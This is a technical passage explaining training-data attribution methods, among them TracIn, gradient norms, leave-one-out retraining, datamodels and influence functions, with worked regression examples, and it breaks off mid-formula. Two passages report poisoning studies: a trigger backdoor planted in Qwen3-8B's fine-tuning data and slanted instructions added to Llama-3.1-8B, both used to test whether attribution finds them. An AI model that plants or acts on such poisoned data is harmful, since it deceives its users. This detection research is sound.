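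Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so the usual version computes the products at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate and adds them up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In the digit network, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step version better than scores from the last checkpoint, where the gradients had become small. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled pictures with an image classifier, scores from an early checkpoint ranked more deer and frogs highly, while scores from a later one ranked more trucks highly. They suggest that the network learned to recognize these classes at different times.

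The checkpoint version can also score a text that the model never trained on, by estimating the effect that training on it would have had at each checkpoint. But a self-reported rating comes only from the current version of the model, while the sum includes effects on earlier versions. The last checkpoint alone is therefore a closer match to a question about the next update.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal form of TracIn assumes single-example batches and gradient descent without momentum, which is unrealistic. TracIn also adds up the immediate effects of updates without accounting for how later steps change them.

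### Whether the gain survives

Later training can erase a gain. Suppose that after the single step on A or B, the regression takes ten more steps on the average loss of all six examples, again at a learning rate of 0.1. The data pull *w*₁ back towards 1.5 by about 27% of the remaining distance at each step, but pull *w*₂ back towards 2 by only about 3%. Compared with a model that never took the extra step, the results are:

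| Fall in the example's own loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the update | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| After ten further steps | 0.16 | 0.27 |

A taught more if the tester measures at once, and B taught more if the tester waits.

Chang, Park and colleagues found that language models also forget part of what an update teaches them. An effect can still last thousands of steps. Xu and colleagues inserted one batch of about 490,000 tokens at step 5,000 of a training run and kept its contents out of all other batches. At step 10,000, the loss on that batch was still 0.030 lower than in an otherwise identical run without it. With their own optimizer, which gives more weight to old gradients, the difference was 0.016. The batch contained 480 sequences, so the result doesn't show that the effect of a single text would be detectable after 5,000 steps.

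Part of a batch's lasting effect can be stored in the optimizer's state. At step 7,500, Xu and colleagues deleted the batch's contribution from the long-term average that their optimizer keeps, and left the parameters unchanged. By step 10,000, the loss on the batch was 3.048, compared with 3.038 when they kept the contribution. With this kind of optimizer, a tester who saves only the parameters would miss some of the batch's remaining effect.

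Estimating an early update's effect on the final loss is much harder than estimating its immediate effect. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested formulas that estimate how a small change carries through all the later steps of a run. To measure the true effect, they left an example out of one update, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and compared the final losses. They distinguish three sources of error. The formula may not match the real training procedure, for instance by assuming plain gradient descent when the run used AdamW. It may also treat nonlinear changes as linear. Rounding and variation between runs on the same hardware add error to the retraining itself, though this error was relatively small.

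Matching the optimizer helped in all four of their settings. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with the true values at the highest and lowest learning rates shown in their main results:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
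| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The largest relative improvement was from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still almost no agreement. For GPT-2, the correction makes a weak reference fairly good. Llama 3.2-1B reached only 0.276 at the highest rate, even though the run used just 512 training examples. Each language-model correlation also uses only 50 removed examples.

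Once the formula matched the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of remaining steps determined most of the error. Each step adds a small inaccuracy, which is larger at higher learning rates, and these inaccuracies build up until the end of the run. In the digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, at all three learning rates tested. Using a formula for the wrong optimizer accounted for a growing share of the error towards the end of training, so matching the formula to the optimizer matters most when estimating short-term effects.

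Measuring the loss a few steps after the update may be a useful compromise between measuring it immediately and waiting until training ends. When Deng and colleagues used their estimates to select training data for the fully connected network, they tried looking 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps ahead. The best choice was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Over so few steps, someone testing a modest number of texts can run the steps with and without each text instead of estimating the effect.

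## Using the gradient norm

A tester with thousands of texts to score may prefer not to update the model at all. The gradient norm needs one run of the model on each text and one backward pass, which computes the derivative of the text's loss with respect to every parameter. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives:

‖∇L(z, θ)‖ = √( Σ_i (∂L(z, θ)/∂θ_i)² ).

The tester doesn't need to choose a query or learning rate, or restore a checkpoint afterwards. In the regression with six examples, the gradient norm at the fitted weights is 6 for A and 2 for B.

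Training software normally computes only a batch's average gradient, and storing a separate gradient for every text takes a lot of memory. A shortcut avoids this. A's norm of 6 is the length of its input, 2, times the size of its error, 3. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, allows the same factoring. A text has many tokens, whose gradients can cancel, so the calculation must compare every pair of them. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the formula

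‖∇_W L‖² = Σ_t Σ_u (x_t · x_u)(y_t · y_u),

where x_t is the layer's input at token *t* and y_t is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output there. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) uses this approach for private training, which limits how far any one example can move the model and so needs every example's norm. For the layer that holds GPT-2's vocabulary, it reduces memory use by a factor of at least 22.

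### What a large norm guarantees

The squared norm times the learning rate is the first-order estimate of the fall in the example's own loss. For any other query *q*, the norm gives only an upper limit on the first-order change:

η |∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)| ≤ η ‖∇L(q, θ)‖ ‖∇L(z, θ)‖.

An example with a tiny gradient therefore can't have much effect on any query in one small step, but an example with a large gradient may affect some queries a lot and others little or not at all. For instance, A has the largest norm in the regression. It has no effect on B, but it harms the three examples that share its input as much as the limit allows.

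### The GraNd score

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used this limit to argue that a training set can do without the examples that have small gradients. Their GraNd score is the expected gradient norm at a given time *t* in training,

GraNd_t(z) = E ‖∇L(z, θ_t)‖,

where the average covers training runs with different random starting weights and data orders. They averaged ten runs, removed the lowest-scoring images and trained new networks on the rest. With scores from early in training, they could remove half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, without affecting accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, removing a quarter cost about 1%.

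The averaging was necessary because norms from a single network early in training did not work. Paul and colleagues concluded that the averaged scores describe the dataset rather than any particular network. That suits pruning but is a problem for testing self-reports, which concern one model. Computing the norm at that model's checkpoint measures the right model, but the pruning results don't support that measurement. Pruning also tests many examples together. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between GraNd and memorization values, which estimate how much a network's performance on an example depends on having trained on it.

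The highest-scoring examples are sometimes better left out. Paul and colleagues showed this with a simpler score, EL2N, which is the length of the vector obtained by subtracting the correct answer (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others) from the predicted probabilities. EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the network's different outputs are about equally long and at right angles. When they kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out the roughly 500 images with the highest scores. After they randomized 10% of the labels, the best selection left out more. With the original labels and half of the data kept, removing the top scorers no longer helped.

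The paper's first version also reported that GraNd worked at initialization, before the networks had learned anything. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this with either the original code, updated, or a new implementation. Selecting images by their score at initialization did no better than selecting them at random. The scores closely followed the input norm, which is the length of the vector of pixel values. The reason can be seen in a simple classifier, where the gradient norm is the input norm times a factor that depends on the error. Before training, the error is about the same size on every image, so the score varies mainly with the input norm.

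Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues had used. The bug made Flax load the latest checkpoint instead of the requested one from step 0, so the "untrained" networks had already been trained. Scores from later in training did hold up in Kirsch's experiments. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper and withdrawn the claim about initialization.

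*Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) later tested GraNd on models that generate pictures of faces. GraNd was not the best way to choose training images, although choosing those with the lowest scores was very harmful.

### Equal norms, different updates

One example's gradient norm does not measure whether the rest of the batch cancels that gradient, as happens to A at the regression's fitted weights. It also does not measure curvature, which is why B's smaller gain outlasted A's after ten further steps.

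The link between the squared norm and the fall in loss also depends on using plain gradient descent. When Adam starts with an empty state, its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero derivative by about the learning rate. To first order, the example's own loss therefore falls by about the learning rate times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The gradients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a norm of 2, but their absolute derivatives sum to 2 and 4, so the second example's loss falls about twice as far. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, accounts for this by replacing each training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make, using Adam's running averages from a short warm-up run.

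Even for a fixed model, the norm depends on how the programmer writes the parameters. Suppose the regression stores *v* = 10*w*₁ instead of *w*₁. Every prediction stays the same, but A's derivative shrinks from −6 to −0.6, and B now has the larger norm. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, made such changes in language models. The attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, multiplies two weight matrices. Kim scaled one up and the other down by the same factor, which left the predictions unchanged. After the rescaling, a median of 20.8% of examples had moved from one side of the original median norm to the other. The rescaling also made many gradients longer, so some of these examples may have crossed the original median without changing rank.

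Kim concludes that raw gradient norms are not properties of the function a model has learned. They still describe a plain gradient step on the parameters as stored, so a tester can use the norm to predict the next such step, but should be wary of treating it as a measure of what is new to the model.

### Length, rare words and wrong labels

Language-model training usually averages the loss over a text's tokens, so the text's gradient is an average of token gradients that point in different directions. If 100 token gradients had equal norms and unrelated directions, the norm of their average would be about a tenth as large. Longer texts therefore tend to have smaller gradient norms. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in instruction data, where examples pair a request with an answer. Choosing data by unscaled gradient products favoured short answers and made the trained model markedly worse.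 *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports the same negative correlation between length and norm at checkpoints throughout the fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B, and *LearnAlign* (2025) reports it in reinforcement learning.

Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it can reverse the bias toward short texts, because longer texts then contribute more token gradients to the sum. Scaling all gradients to the same norm, as Xia and colleagues did, removes the differences in norm but may not remove the bias. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), influence scores still correlated with text length after this correction, possibly because averaging also changes the gradient's direction. If a model just rated short texts higher, its ratings could still match its gradient norms, so a self-report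 test has to control for text length.

Surprising tokens increase the gradient norm. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that a token's gradient norm is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.99 therefore hardly changes the model. But the norm levels off for very unlikely tokens. When the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, one minus the probability barely changes, while the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Loss and gradient norm can therefore rank two surprising texts differently.

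Yang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and took one step using only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, which have large gradients. This changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than a step on those likely tokens did. In ordinary steps on all tokens, the large gradients moved many probabilities in the wrong direction, and slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens that training was meant to encourage became more probable.

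A rare word can have a large gradient each time it appears and still receive little training in total. *TIDE* (2026) derives a theoretical bound on this total for embeddings, the vectors of parameters that a model stores for each token. Under assumptions about typical gradient sizes, the squared gradients for a token that occurs once add up over a run to at most about a hundred-thousandth of the total for a very common token. To measure how much a word mattered over the whole run, a tester would need the sum of its squared gradients rather than the norm at one occurrence.

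Wrong labels also raise the norm at first. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99. The error vector has a length of about 0.014 if the label is right and 1.4 if it is wrong. Once the network has memorized the wrong label, its error on that example is small, and so is the gradient.

This may help to explain why the gradient norm did poorly in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions that included planted examples. These taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a particular context, which it then did about 81% of the time. They then ranked the training data to try to find the planted examples, and scored each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores close to the share of planted examples.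 The gradient norm scored 0.115, and random selection scored 0.105. In the top 5% of its ranking, the norm found slightly fewer planted examples than random selection did.

The best method in that test, TracIn with the model's raw score for the target answer as the behaviour, scored 0.872. Its advantage over the gradient norm was a query specifying which behaviour to trace. Gradient similarity with the loss on the whole response also used a query but scored only 0.092.

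### Subtracting the norm or replacing it

A large gradient can even count against an example. The score from *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, which penalizes large updates, is

influence(z) = 2 Δ_z · (θ* − θ) − Δ_z · Δ.

Here θ* is the parameters at the end of training, Δ_z is the example's share of the update, and Δ is the whole batch's update. The first term increases with movement toward θ*. If the updates from the examples in the batch are orthogonal to one another, the penalty is the squared learning rate times the squared gradient norm.

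Suppose the regression starts at weights (0, 0) and takes one step on a single example with a learning rate of 0.3. A's gradient norm is 12 and B's is 4. The step on A moves *w*₁ to 3.6, past its final value of 1.5, and A's influence is −2.16. The step on B moves *w*₂ to 1.2, closer to its final value of 2, and B's influence is 3.36. At a learning rate of 0.1, A no longer overshoots, and its influence is higher than B's, 2.16 against 1.44. The penalty grows with the square of the learning rate while the reward grows linearly, so the penalty matters little when steps are small.

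The measure's results for the Pythia models changed over the course of training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about 0–1% of sampled texts moved the parameters away from their final values during most of the first 70,000 steps, compared with 8–10% near the end. The texts that a fully trained model found hardest had extra influence only in the middle of training. Texts about literature ranked relatively high early on, and scientific and technical texts ranked higher later. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, although these models used an adaptive optimizer. It also needs the final parameters, so a tester could not use it to score an update before training ends.

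Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, compare each gradient with past ones instead. Their score is

GMC(z) = (1/√d) Σ_i |g_i m_i| / s_i,

where *d* is the number of parameters, g_i is the example's derivative for parameter *i*, and m_i is a running average of earlier derivatives. The scale s_i, based on recent squared derivatives and the size of the parameter, keeps a few parameters from dominating the sum. If random labels push a parameter up by 1 and down by 1 in turn, the norm stays at 1 but the running average stays near zero, and so does the score.

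Blad and colleagues tested this with an image classifier and a program that chose which group of images to train it on next. In some groups the labels changed at random each time, so the classifier could never learn to predict them fully. Choosing groups by the classifier's loss made the average loss over training 23% higher than choosing them evenly, and choosing by the squared gradient norm made it 7% higher. Choosing by their own score did about as well as choosing evenly, so it avoided the distraction of noise but did not speed up learning.

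The score has a different weakness as a reference for self-reports, because it is high when an example affects parameters that training is already changing in a consistent direction. The gradient of a text on a subject absent from recent training may share little with earlier gradients, so the text may score low even if one update on it would teach the model a new fact. Because the formula takes absolute values, an example that reverses recent learning can also score as high as one that continues it.

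## Retraining without the example

Leave-one-out retraining trains a new model without the example and compares it with the model trained on all the data. A single update and a gradient norm, by contrast, both concern the effect of adding an example.

Researchers often treat this comparison as the gold standard because it makes the change whose effect other methods only estimate. It doesn't require small steps, plain gradient descent or training that has reached a minimum. But it measures only what the example added given all the others, so each of a hundred copies of the same fact scores near zero.

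In the regression with six examples, retraining without A lowers the prediction for A's input from 3 to 2, so A's loss rises from 4.5 to 8, an increase of 3.5. Without B, the only example that affects *w*₂ has target 0, so *w*₂ falls from 2 to 0 and B's loss rises from 2 to 8, an increase of 6. By this measure B taught the model more, although A's gradient norm is three times as large.

The order reverses because of leverage, an example's share of the data that determine its own prediction. Here it is the example's squared input divided by the sum of squared inputs for the same weight, so A's leverage is 4/16 and B's is 1/2. In linear regression, removing an example changes its residual from *e* to

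e / (1 − h),

where *h* is the leverage. This gives 3/(1 − 1/4) = 4 for A and 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 for B. A model that has never trained on them misses both targets by 4. Training on B halves that error, while training on A removes only a quarter of it.

### Two runs on the same data

Unlike the regression, a neural network can reach many different solutions in training, and a tiny change can alter which one it reaches. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from the same seed, but multiplied one weight in one of the two networks by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. In short runs, changing the weight caused less disagreement (7.0–7.5%) than changing the seed (about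 8.5%).

Removing an example slightly disturbs training, so a single retraining could produce a different network even if the example had taught the original nothing. In a large dataset, the example's real effect is usually much smaller than the effect of changing the random seed.

Averaging over many queries hides how much the results on individual queries vary between runs. Across 60,000 of Jordan's longer runs, accuracy on the whole test set had a mean of 94.42% and a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Yet 64% of the networks misclassified one of the test images, and 39% misclassified another. A test of self-reports usually needs the effect on one text or a few paraphrases, which are too few to average out much of this variation. The loss is a finer measure than right or wrong, but Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report that losses on particular test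 inputs also vary considerably between runs.

Language models trained with different seeds also end up different. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their seed and averaged their predictions. Averaging identical models would not lower the loss, but averaging three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the same data. Changing only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit, so fixing just one of them doesn't make two language models alike.

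A tester can measure this noise by repeating the full-data run with new seeds and recording how much the query's loss varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a check for fine-tuning, in which the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote for a benchmark score. Differences that had looked like effects of the training recipe were too small for the measurement to resolve.

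### Averaging over seeds

Expected leave-one-out averages the effect of removal over the randomness in training:

ELOO(z, q) = E_s[ L(q, θ_s(D without z)) − L(q, θ_s(D)) ].

Here θ_s(D) denotes the parameters that result from training on dataset D with seed *s*, and E_s denotes the average over seeds. In practice, the average covers a limited number of seeds, so some noise remains.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, removed single training examples and recorded the networks' output on one query. The correlation between the predicted and actual outputs after each removal was close to zero for individual runs. It rose towards 90% when they averaged over seeds first, but only with hundreds of seeds for each removed example. The effects were therefore real and predictable, but a single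 retraining could not show them. A language model could need quite a different number of seeds from this small regression task.

### Sharing the seed

A paired design gives the full run and the reduced run the same starting weights and data order, so that luck common to both cancels out. Suppose the loss on the query has variance σ² across seeds in both kinds of run, and the paired losses have correlation *r*. The variance of their difference is then

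2σ²(1 − r).

With independent seeds, *r* is zero. If pairing raises it to 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth of its former value.

Removing the example must leave the rest of the data in place. If a program drops the example from a list and then cuts the list into batches of eight, every later example moves up one position, which changes all the later batches. Li and colleagues avoided this when they tested LoRIF, the attribution method they also checked with the tail-patch score. They deleted the example from its own batch, which shrank from eight examples to seven, and left the other batches unchanged. They also picked the examples to remove at random before computing any scores, because otherwise they might have tested their method only on the examples it ranked highest.

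Pairing cannot remove the divergence that the missing example causes. The two runs have slightly different parameters from the first batch that lacks it, and Jordan found that changing only the first batch had a similar effect to changing one weight. In a long run, *r* may therefore fall close to zero. The later Jordan disturbed a network, the less its predictions differed from those of the undisturbed one, so pairing should help most in short fine-tuning runs and with texts that appear late. Averaging is still necessary because a text's effect can depend on the seed. Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed, but it isn't required, and the concrete experiment used independent seeds throughout.

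For a fixed query, noise in the full-data run doesn't affect the ranking, because the tester subtracts the same full-data loss from the result for every removed example. If each text is its own query, the full-data losses differ from text to text, so their noise affects the ranking.

### The cost for fifty examples

Li and colleagues removed 50 examples, one at a time, with 50 seeds. Each seed needs one full-data run and 50 reduced runs, so the total is

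50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs.

A separate full-data run for every comparison would have raised the total from 2,550 runs to 5,000. If one fine-tuning run takes ten minutes on a single processor, 2,550 of them take 425 hours, or almost 18 days. The same number of week-long pretraining runs would take 49 years on that hardware.

Pairing saves more computation when training makes a single pass through the data, because the full and reduced runs are identical up to the batch that contains the removed text. The reduced run can therefore start from a checkpoint saved just before that batch. If the 50 texts are spread evenly through the run, each reduced run takes half as much computation as a full one on average. The total falls to the equivalent of 50 × (1 + 25) = 1,300 full runs, which is still too much for a large model. A tester could instead measure a few texts with many seeds or many texts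 with few seeds, but the second option gives noisier values.

### Comparing whole distributions

Expected leave-one-out compares only the average outcomes with and without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distributions instead, which they call distributional attribution. Besides the change in the mean, they consider the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of runs, this distance is the root mean square of the gaps between outcomes when both sets are sorted and paired in order.

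The Wasserstein distance and the change in variance can both detect a text that lowers a query's loss by 1 in half of the runs and raises it by 1 in the other half. The mean misses this effect because the changes cancel. If the loss is always 2 without the text, it is 1 or 3 with it, so the Wasserstein distance is 1, and removing the text lowers the variance from 1 to 0.

The choice of measure affects which training data ranks as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random groups of training data, retrained, and ranked the groups by each kind of influence. In the concrete network, the top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their groups. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they shared 54%. The overlap between mean influence and change in variance was only 8% in the concrete network and 11% in the digit network, about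 what chance would give.

The mean is a better measure of how much a text helps, because a Wasserstein distance has no sign and so is the same for help and harm. The distance is also above zero for two sets of runs on identical data, because their outcomes never match exactly. The tester would need to subtract that baseline or at least report it.

Panda and colleagues instead ask how easily a statistical test could tell whether a model had trained on the example. Their f-influence is a curve that gives the lowest rate of missed detections any test can achieve at each rate of false alarms. If the losses with and without the example follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single number μ describes the whole curve. μ is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation across seeds.

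For instance, if removing a text raises the average loss by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.1, μ is 0.2. A test that uses one model's loss and has a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the removal only about 7% of the time.

In general, the curve doesn't put examples in a single order. In an illustration by Panda and colleagues, removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% but only in a tenth of runs, so the average effects are equal. Someone who retrains once will probably gain more by removing the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best will gain more by removing the second. Panda and colleagues argue that this ambiguity disappears in ordinary training because a run combines many similar small steps. By a result like the central limit theorem, the curve approaches a normal distribution, so ranking by μ is enough.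 Their argument applies in the limit of very many steps, and a tester with enough runs can check whether the losses look normal.

Measuring μ directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the example. Panda and colleagues devised an algorithm that needs only one run, plus an auxiliary model to reduce correlated noise. At many points in the run, the algorithm multiplies the gradient on the query by the gradients of batches with and without the example. The score measures how well a test can distinguish these two sets of products. But the run always includes the example, so the algorithm never measures what training without it would produce, which makes it closer to TracIn than to leave-one-out.

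A test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, added 50 instructions slanted against a politician to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. Across three training runs, the scores also varied much less relative to their size. Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a score based on the length of each text would be perfectly stable across runs.

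### Retraining on random subsets

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to detect. Suppose a dataset has *n* examples whose separate effects add up and have a standard deviation of δ. If the tester trains on random halves of the data, the outcomes have a standard deviation of about δ√n/2 across halves. For 10,000 examples that is 50 times the standard deviation across single removals, while the seed noise may stay about the same.

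The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses such subsets to evaluate an attribution method. Let S₁, …, S_M be random subsets of the training data, *f* the behaviour measured on query *q*, and τ(z, q) the method's score for example *z*. Then

LDS(q) = ρ( [E_s f(q, θ_s(S_j))]_j , [Σ_{z in S_j} τ(z, q)]_j ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over the *M* subsets. The first list holds the average results of actual training. The second holds the method's predictions, which are the sums of the scores of the examples in each subset.

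Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and averaged the LDS over 100 queries. For GPT-2 they fine-tuned 1,000 models for the reference results. These runs take about as much compute as 500 full runs, since each covers half the data, and they test scores for the whole training set instead of 50 chosen examples.

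Seed noise lowers the measured LDS even if the scores are perfect. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) estimates this noise from repeated runs on the same subsets and corrects for it.

A method can have a high LDS even if most of its scores for individual examples are wrong. Suppose ten of 10,000 examples have an effect of 10 or −10 on the query, and the effects of the rest are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. A method that scores the ten correctly and gives the other 9,990 random scores with the same standard deviation, unrelated to their true effects, would have an LDS of about 0.96, because the ten large effects determine almost all of the variation between subsets. A tester who used this method to check self-reports on ordinary texts would be comparing the ratings with random numbers.

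Training on subsets also changes the effect that the scores have to predict. A model trained on half of the data lacks many texts that could make up for a missing one, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes only one text. Scores that work well at half size may therefore poorly predict the effect of removing one text from the full dataset.

### Examples that work together

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows how leave-one-out relates to the Shapley and Banzhaf values. All three depend on g(t), the average gain from adding an example when each of the other examples is in the training data with probability *t*. Leave-one-out is g(1), since all the others are present. The Banzhaf value is g(1/2), and the Shapley value is the average of g(t) over all *t* from 0 to 1.

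Consider a question that a model answers correctly if it has trained on any one of three copies of a fact, and another question that requires three different facts together. Let a correct answer be worth 1:

| Value of each example | Three copies of one fact | Three facts needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain g(t) | (1 − t)² | t² |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |

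Leave-one-out separates the two cases completely, but in both cases its values fail to add up to 1, the effect of removing all three examples. The Shapley values do add up to 1, but they are the same in both cases. Training on random halves, which corresponds to *t* = 1/2, doesn't distinguish the cases either. Even the best fixed scores for the three examples would explain only three sevenths of the variance in the answers across random subsets, because a fixed score assumes that an example adds the same amount whatever else is in the data.

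Heidari and colleagues built a task with both kinds of interaction. A transformer had to apply a sequence of relations to a starting number, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Some of the 24 groups of training data taught the same relation, so one could replace another, while groups that taught different relations were useful only together. The researchers trained a new transformer on each of many subsets of the groups and fitted models to predict the results for other subsets.

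A linear model, which gives each group one fixed score, had a normalized squared error of 0.687 with 512 observed subsets. Doubling the number of subsets reduced the error only to 0.669, so too little data was not the main problem. With the same 1,024 subsets, a tensor network, which can represent interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters, had an error of 0.071. It also predicted more accurately the effect of removing all the groups that taught one relation.

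The task was built to contain strong interactions, and the advantage was smaller on other tasks. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on associations between sports and music, fixed scores explained 58% of the variance in results for unseen subsets and a single tensor network explained 67%. In a news classification task, the tensor networks did only slightly better with one number of observed subsets, and simpler models often did better with others. The error from giving each text a single score therefore depends on the data. A tester who suspects that several texts overlap can remove them one at a time and then together, and check whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect.

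## Estimating removal with influence functions and EK-FAC

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example, using only derivatives at the trained model's final parameters. Frank Hampel developed the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The formula comes from giving one example slightly less weight than the others.

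Let the training loss be the sum of the losses on all examples, and reduce the weight of example *z* from 1 to 1 − ε. The best parameters for the new loss are

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [ Σ_i L(z_i, θ) − ε L(z, θ) ].

With ε = 0 this is the model trained on all the data, and with ε = 1 it is the model trained without *z*. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H θ′(0) − ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. Hence

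θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the rate at which the parameters move as *z* loses weight. The inverse Hessian shortens the movement in directions of high curvature and lengthens it in flat ones. The chain rule then gives the effect on a query *q*:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive value means that removing *z* would raise the loss on *q*. Replacing H with the identity matrix reduces the expression to the dot product of the two gradients.

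The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A large network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The derivation also gives only the slope at ε = 0, so the tester must extrapolate from there to ε = 1.

### The regression again

The regression with six examples is exactly at its only minimum, so any error must come from extending the slope. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 16 for *w*₁ and 2 for *w*₂. Self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, is therefore 6²/16 = 2.25 for A and 2²/2 = 2 for B. Retraining gave 3.5 for A and 6 for B, so both estimates are too low and rank the examples in the wrong order.

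Leverage explains the error. For an example with residual *e* and leverage *h*, self-influence in linear regression is *e*²*h*, while the true effect of removal is

e²h · (1 − h/2) / (1 − h)².

The true effect is thus 1.56 times the estimate for A, whose leverage is 1/4, and three times the estimate for B, whose leverage is 1/2. The estimates are too small because they use a Hessian that still includes the removed example's curvature. B supplies half of the curvature along *w*₂, so the influence function predicts that *w*₂ will fall from 2 to 1, but *w*₂ falls to 0. For A, the prediction for *w*₁ is 1.125 and the true value is 1.

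The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of weights, so they are small on average when examples greatly outnumber weights. But a linear model with as many weights as examples can usually fit every target exactly. Each example then has a leverage of 1, a residual of zero and a self-influence of zero, even though removing it might greatly change the model's prediction for it. Self-influence can similarly understate the effect of removing a text that a network has memorized, because the text's gradient is nearly zero by the end of training.

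### Damping

A network's Hessian can have eigenvalues that are zero or negative, where an eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's natural directions. A zero makes the matrix impossible to invert, and a value close to zero makes the inverse enormous. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds the constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the regression it has this effect:

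| Damping λ | Self-influence of A | Self-influence of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 8.4 |

A damping of 2 barely changes A's score but halves B's, because B's gradient lies along the flatter direction. As λ grows, it outweighs the real curvature, and the ratio of the two scores approaches 9, the ratio of the squared gradient norms. Heavily damped self-influence is therefore nearly proportional to the squared gradient norm. If self-influence and gradient norm agree in a test, the choice of λ may be the reason, so the results should state λ.

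### Solving without the matrix

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of *Np*² + *p*³ operations for a model with *p* parameters and *N* examples. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

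The formula needs only the product of the inverse with a gradient, and iterative solvers can approximate that product without storing the matrix. LiSSA, the solver most common in this work, starts from the gradient **v** and repeats

r_j = v + (I − α(H + λI)) r_{j−1},

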